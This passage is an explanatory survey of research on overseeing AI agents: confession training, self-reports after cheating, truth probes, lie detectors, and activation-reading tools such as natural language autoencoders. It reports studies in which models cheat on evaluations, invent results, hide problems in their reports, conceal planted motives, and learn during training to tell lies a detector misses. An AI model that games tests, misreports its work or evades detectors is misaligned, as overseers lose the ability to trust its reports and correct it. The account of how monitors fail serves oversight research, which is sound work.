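OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in its training, including ones that could lead a model to invent facts, ignore instructions or cheat. Averaged over the tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehavior. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of that honesty was there before.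 Many of the remaining failures seem to have come from confusion, since a model that takes an invented fact to be true won't report that it invented it.

### What the grader still has to check

Separating the rewards makes candor free, but something still has to make it pay. Suppose an agent has copied its essay from one of the library's 10,000 books and earns 1 if the grader accepts its confession as honest and 0 if not. Let d be the probability that the grader catches a false denial and a the probability that it accepts a true admission. Admitting the copying pays better when

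a > 1 − d

If the grader finds the source 1% of the time, a denial earns 0.99 on average. An admission can name the book for the grader to check, so *a* may be very close to 1, and honesty can then earn more than denial even with a weak grader. Joglekar and colleagues rely on a similar hope, that the easiest way for a model to get a high score for its confession is to report its misbehavior.

In this example, the advantage is one part in a hundred. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of true admissions, perhaps because it misreads the book, a falls to 0.98 and denial has the higher expected reward. The grader is also the same kind of overseer that couldn't check the essay. When it has the log of a run, as it would with a coding agent that skipped its tests, d can be high and the method should work well. When only the agent knows what happened, it may still confess honestly out of habits learned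 in cases the grader could check, but the reward adds little incentive to do so.

There is some evidence of such carryover. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives that researchers had given them. Overseers would need honesty to generalize this far. But these researchers knew what a true confession would contain because the objectives were planted, and nobody would know that about an objective that arose by accident.

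The same paper points out that confession training changes the weights that also produce the answer, so it could in theory make a model worse at its task even though confessions and answers are rewarded separately. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a small set of additional weights to report honestly. These weights are active only while the model reports on itself, so training them cannot change the agent's ordinary behavior.

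Simply asking for a second report may achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) examined a structured record that a model filled in at a user's request while writing its answer. The model had no special training for this, and the record matched the answer, so an overseer who received both would have learned little more than from either one alone. The experiment didn't compare the record with a trained confession, so it doesn't show whether the training or the timing makes the difference.

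### Confessions to things that never happened

A grader that cannot check a confession may also reward false admissions. For example, an agent could learn to write "I may have relied too heavily on one source" after every essay, because the claim is hard to refute. The confession would then give the overseer no information.

Models confess falsely even without any such training. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about traits that other researchers had trained into other models. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it had never learned, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. If 5 models in 100 had such a trait and all 5 confessed, a false confession rate of 20% would add 19 confessions from the other 95, and only about one confession in five would be true. At a rate of 2.5%,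 about two in three would be true.

Detail doesn't make a confession credible either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained models to imitate other models with hidden quirks, then asked them about their goals. One model that had imitated an ordinary model with no quirk still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximizing engagement and data. The question had largely determined the specifics. Among the 14 models with real quirks, confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and with the wording of the question. If an investigator rewords a question until the model confesses, the confession may be true or may only be a result of the wording.

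An overseer can often check the log to see whether a coding agent took an action it confessed to, but there is no such record of the agent's goals or motives.

### Both methods on the same runs

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried both methods on models that had attempted to cheat. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network, and the rules limited what they could attack. A monitoring model read each full run, and AISI checked its results against cheating that people had identified. Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat at least some of the time.

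When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they reported the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding of the rules. Their written reasoning was no more dependable, and often they wrote nothing about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in question, because it decides how much to write before each action. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

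AISI's figures probably overstate how well both methods work. Its sample contains only cheating that the monitor found in the models' actions and reasoning, so it would miss any attempt that left no recognizable trace in either.

Agents may also be least willing to disclose problems when they have cheated. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions tasks in which a faulty test conflicted with the instructions. After correcting for errors in its keyword search, the study estimates that agents that hadn't cheated mentioned the conflict in about 83% of their final reports, and agents that had cheated in about 51%. Versions that cheated more also disclosed less. Newer versions were considerably more open, at least when they behaved well, and Claude Opus 5 disclosed the conflict in all 60 of its reports. These were ordinary final reports, the kind in which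 agents overclaim, so the agents had no promise that an admission would go unpunished.

Reading the reasoning and asking for a report make different demands on the agent:

| The agent must | For its reasoning to reveal a problem | For a separate report to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Know | The relevant fact, when it acts | The fact, and that it amounts to a problem |
| Be able to say | Whatever it works out in writing | The problem, in words, when asked |
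| Be willing to say | Training hasn't taught it to leave such things out | Admitting the problem pays at least as well as denying it |

The model that lied about failed bookings had read the error message and could easily have repeated it but was unwilling to, so rewarding honest confessions should help a great deal if the grader can see the tool's output. Reading the model's reasoning might also have exposed the lie, but only if it had reasoned about the error in writing. An agent that silently realizes its database change will lose records leaves no sign of this in its written reasoning, but might still tell an overseer who asks. The agent that lists a questionable action and sincerely calls it permitted does report what it did, but the overseer has to judge whether the action was acceptable. The model that restated a faulty proof in its correct form and then certified it may never have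 noticed the fault, in which case neither its reasoning nor its self-report would reveal it.

The two methods can also work together. Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that they could improve monitoring by asking an agent follow-up questions about its work and giving the judge the reasoning the agent wrote before replying. A question about lost records makes the agent consider them again, and this time it may do so in writing.

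## Tests of reading knowledge from a model's internal activity

Written reasoning and confessions reveal only what an agent puts into words. An overseer could also read the agent's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, even when the agent doesn't mention a fact. The reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined for the guarded diamond was meant to read activations in this way. Researchers have since tried simpler versions on language models whose knowledge they had planted or could check.

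### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of *layers*, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To build a *probe*, researchers label some statements as true or false, run the model on them and record the activation h at one layer, often for the last token. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

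is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Here w · h means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. If an activation had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and their weights were 2 and −1, the sum would be 2.5. With b at 0, the probe would give the statement a 92% chance of being true. Researchers can then apply the same weights to statements that nobody has labeled.

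The usual measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC on labeled statements doesn't show which property the probe detects. Like the reporter in the vault example, a probe trained on code that reviewers could assess may detect either actual bugs or whatever a reviewer would object to. These two properties differ only where reviewers are wrong.

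A probe can also learn something unrelated to either. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested probes meant to detect models that deliberately underperform. The probes caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and dishonest text came from the same model. They had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. These probes read numerical summaries of the text rather than the models' own activations, but a probe on activations could have the same problem.

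### Models taught to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so the expected answer was "true" for 12 + 13 = 35 and "false" for 12 + 13 = 25.

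In the most demanding test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The model's answer is nearly always correct in Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either the truth or the model's answer. Only a probe that tracks the truth does well on Bob's prompts.

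The best kind of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best kind of probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions didn't also get harder.

Results varied widely around these averages. On the harder questions, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap for judging the sentiment of reviews but only 40% for science questions. Results also varied by layer. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on its training questions. Developers could follow this rule without knowing the hidden answers.

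They also built a detector that needed no examples of wrong answers. It learned what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. An overseer could use such a detector to decide when to distrust the model, though not to find the right answer.

The models in this experiment learned their mistakes through a small amount of extra training, which may have left their original knowledge largely intact. When the researchers let this training change all the weights instead of making a limited adjustment to them, recovery fell from 76% to 69%. Long training on raters' approval could change a model much more.

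### Sensors that look right when the outcome is bad

Quirky models give wrong answers, but an overseer may also face misleading measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for this problem. One turns the diamond vault into short Python programs. A program puts a diamond object in a list, a "protector" and a "robber" each make changes, and three measurements check the contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. When all three indicate a diamond, the example is a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone.

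The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which a tenth were fake positives. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements. Detection methods could then use the model's activations and all the measurements, but not the truth about the untrusted programs. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a real positive above a fake one.

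One method exploited disagreement between sensors. If the sensors in a vault detect a diamond's shine and hardness but not its name, something has probably interfered with a measurement. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such inconsistent cases, then used it on cases where every sensor agreed. A second set of examples consisted of stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. This method was the best on those stories, but it scored far below a probe trained on the correct answers, which was nearly perfect.

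On the same stories, probes trained only on easy, trusted examples did worse than chance because they tended to rank the fake successes above the real ones. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper's text and its summary table disagree about how close they came to the ceiling. On a set of programming problems with incomplete tests, the simple baselines did better than most of the specialized methods, and no method came close to the ceiling. In all these experiments, the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves rather than observing a model do it, so the benchmarks test detection but not whether training would produce such behavior.

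### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has concentrated on detecting lies, and early scores were very high. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, cite probes that, in particular test scenarios, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But according to Anthropic researchers who studied lies in 12 settings, Kretschmar and colleagues' *Liars' Bench* (2025) found that detectors fail to carry over from one type of lie to another.

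*Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, after checking the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they told the user. When a prompt instructed ordinary models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. When the lying came from training, every detector based on activations or on the model's word probabilities did much worse. This result is less hopeful than the one for quirky models, but that test was easier because the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question.

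The check on beliefs matters because *Did you lie?* also found that many earlier test models didn't verifiably hold the belief they were supposed to be hiding. If a model believes the falsehood it states, a detector is correct not to flag it as a lie. Earlier detection successes and failures on such models are therefore hard to interpret.

A lie detector evaluates only what a model asserts, and the Anthropic researchers point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Even a perfect detector would therefore fail to flag the coding agent that speeds up a database query and doesn't mention the lost records.

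### Training with a lie detector

Developers with a good detector will be tempted to use it in training, where the agent can learn to evade it. Cundy and Gleave studied this with about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples, using true labels, and used it to assist simulated raters on the rest. The raters valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the probe missed at 2, and a lie it caught at −1, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

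The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences using either DPO or GRPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from a reward model's scores. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Lies caught during labeling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
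|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, the detector caught enough lies that an agent choosing lies at random would have done better to tell the truth. If the detector catches a share d of all lies, a randomly chosen lie is worth 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, on average. That is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever d is above one third. At 57%, an agent that couldn't tell which lies would pass should expect about 0.3 from lying. The trained model lied anyway because GRPO had led it to the lies that the detector misses. Christiano's condition for sound oversight failed here because the overseer's errors had become predictable to the agent.

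DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. The model doesn't try out new answers during DPO training, so it has little chance to learn which lies the detector would miss. With GRPO, a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at a given detection rate, presumably because it gave the agent better information about what the detector misses.

The third condition was the strength of the penalty that developers often add in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on fixed answers, a strong penalty relative to an honest reference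 model, and a second detector kept out of training.

Some of this advice conflicts with how developers train their strongest models. Methods like DPO usually produce less capable models than methods that let the model explore, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties. The exact thresholds also come from one dataset, simulated raters and a small model that had already learned to be honest.

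In that experiment, the preferences directly rewarded undetected lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas* instead used a coding environment in which models learn on their own to write programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. Training against a deception detector again had mixed results. Some models stayed honest, but others became deceptive in ways the detector missed, so the risk doesn't depend on a rater who prefers lies.

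### Models that describe activations in words

A probe is trained to answer one question, which somebody has to think of and label examples for. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer many different questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. They inserted the original model's activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and added a question in ordinary language. The training set had about a million questions with known answers. Some were about hidden instructions given to the original model, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were about the words just before or after the text the activations came from.

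*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both learn to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success as

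1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

and their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be true or even readable. Before the main training, the researchers therefore taught the verbalizer to write summaries of text, so that it would start out writing meaningful English.

### Checking descriptions against planted secrets

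To test these tools, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. A popular choice is the *Taboo* model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025) trained it to give hints about a word without ever stating it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so a tool can't find it by reading the text.

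The first activation oracles named the secret word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another test, where a model secretly followed an encoded instruction, they scored 59% against 52%. But on one of three such tests, researchers did better without access to the internals, by having the model continue a prompt that began with words like "The secret is".

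Results on Taboo models improved during 2026. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after it learned its secret and looked for regions that only the later activations occupied. For 12 of 21 models, the hidden word ranked first for at least one such region, and for 17 it was in the top four. An investigator who didn't know the word would still have had to decide which region to trust. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained NLAs to describe the same kind of difference. On Qwen2.5-7B models with secrets not used in training, the descriptions named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. But they also began to mention "snow" for several models with other secrets, in up to 12.6% of cases.

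Tests need to measure such false alarms, because a tool that often guesses common words will sometimes be right. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLA descriptions named a model's own secret at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. Because the true secret appears much more often than a wrong one, reading the descriptions at many positions is more useful than reading any single description.

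In a harder test, the secret was a goal rather than a word. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this motive. An AI investigator had to find the common cause of the odd behaviors without seeing the data that had planted the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded less than 3% of the time without an NLA and still only 12% to 15% of the time with one. The choice of layer mattered again, since NLAs trained on a later layer revealed some of the biases but not the motive behind them.

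### When a description is plausible but false

A tool's description of an activation can sound right even if the tool only reconstructed the text the model was reading and answered from that, as any reader could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that a model given the activations for a whole passage could reproduce the passage almost word for word, though a single activation allowed only a partial reconstruction. Planted secrets help with this problem because the secret isn't in the text.

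Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a more natural test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, along with two other traits of writers and books. It nearly always did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the descriptions contained more than it could report from the text when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model wouldn't have needed the descriptions for this. The verbalizer may also have worked out some of the answers itself, a risk that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

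NLA descriptions can contain false claims. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. General themes are right more often than specific details, and claims that recur at several positions are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. These findings all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, and claims about what the model was thinking may be wrong in different ways.

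Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it could refute. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The short stage made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but it has the same problem as training a probe on easy cases, because the verbalizer could become more truthful only about the text that the judge can see rather than in general.

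Researchers can check some claims about a model's thinking by changing its activations. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random changes of the same kind. The descriptions had evidently captured something the model was using, although the original behavior was fragile and the researchers had trouble reproducing it outside their own setup.

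Researchers can also confirm a description with a second method. In a test before Opus 4.6's release, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and its instructions indicated that the user couldn't see the tool's output. From the log alone, this might look like a deliberate cover-up. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, which left room for interpretation. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

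The strongest evidence against relying on these tools comes from behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses to real prompts and edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behavior. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders did not improve on the predictions it made from the transcript alone. The same was true when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

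The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. NLA descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and better training methods didn't help. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances.

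An overseer often needs to know only whether the agent had a certain fact, which is a simpler question than what caused its behavior. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken. They kept the runs in which Qwen3-8B invented a result without disclosing that it had done so. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the records as invented. Scores varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs on this test.

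The computation required limits how much of a run an overseer can search this way. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of the activations over a stretch of text. This made invented results easier to find, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find because they show up most clearly at a few positions. An agent's knowledge that its database change loses records might also show up at only a few positions. The overseer could check a description that mentioned lost records by opening the forum thread, so a false lead would waste little time. But a description that didn't mention them would be only weak evidence that the agent hadn't noticed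 the warning.
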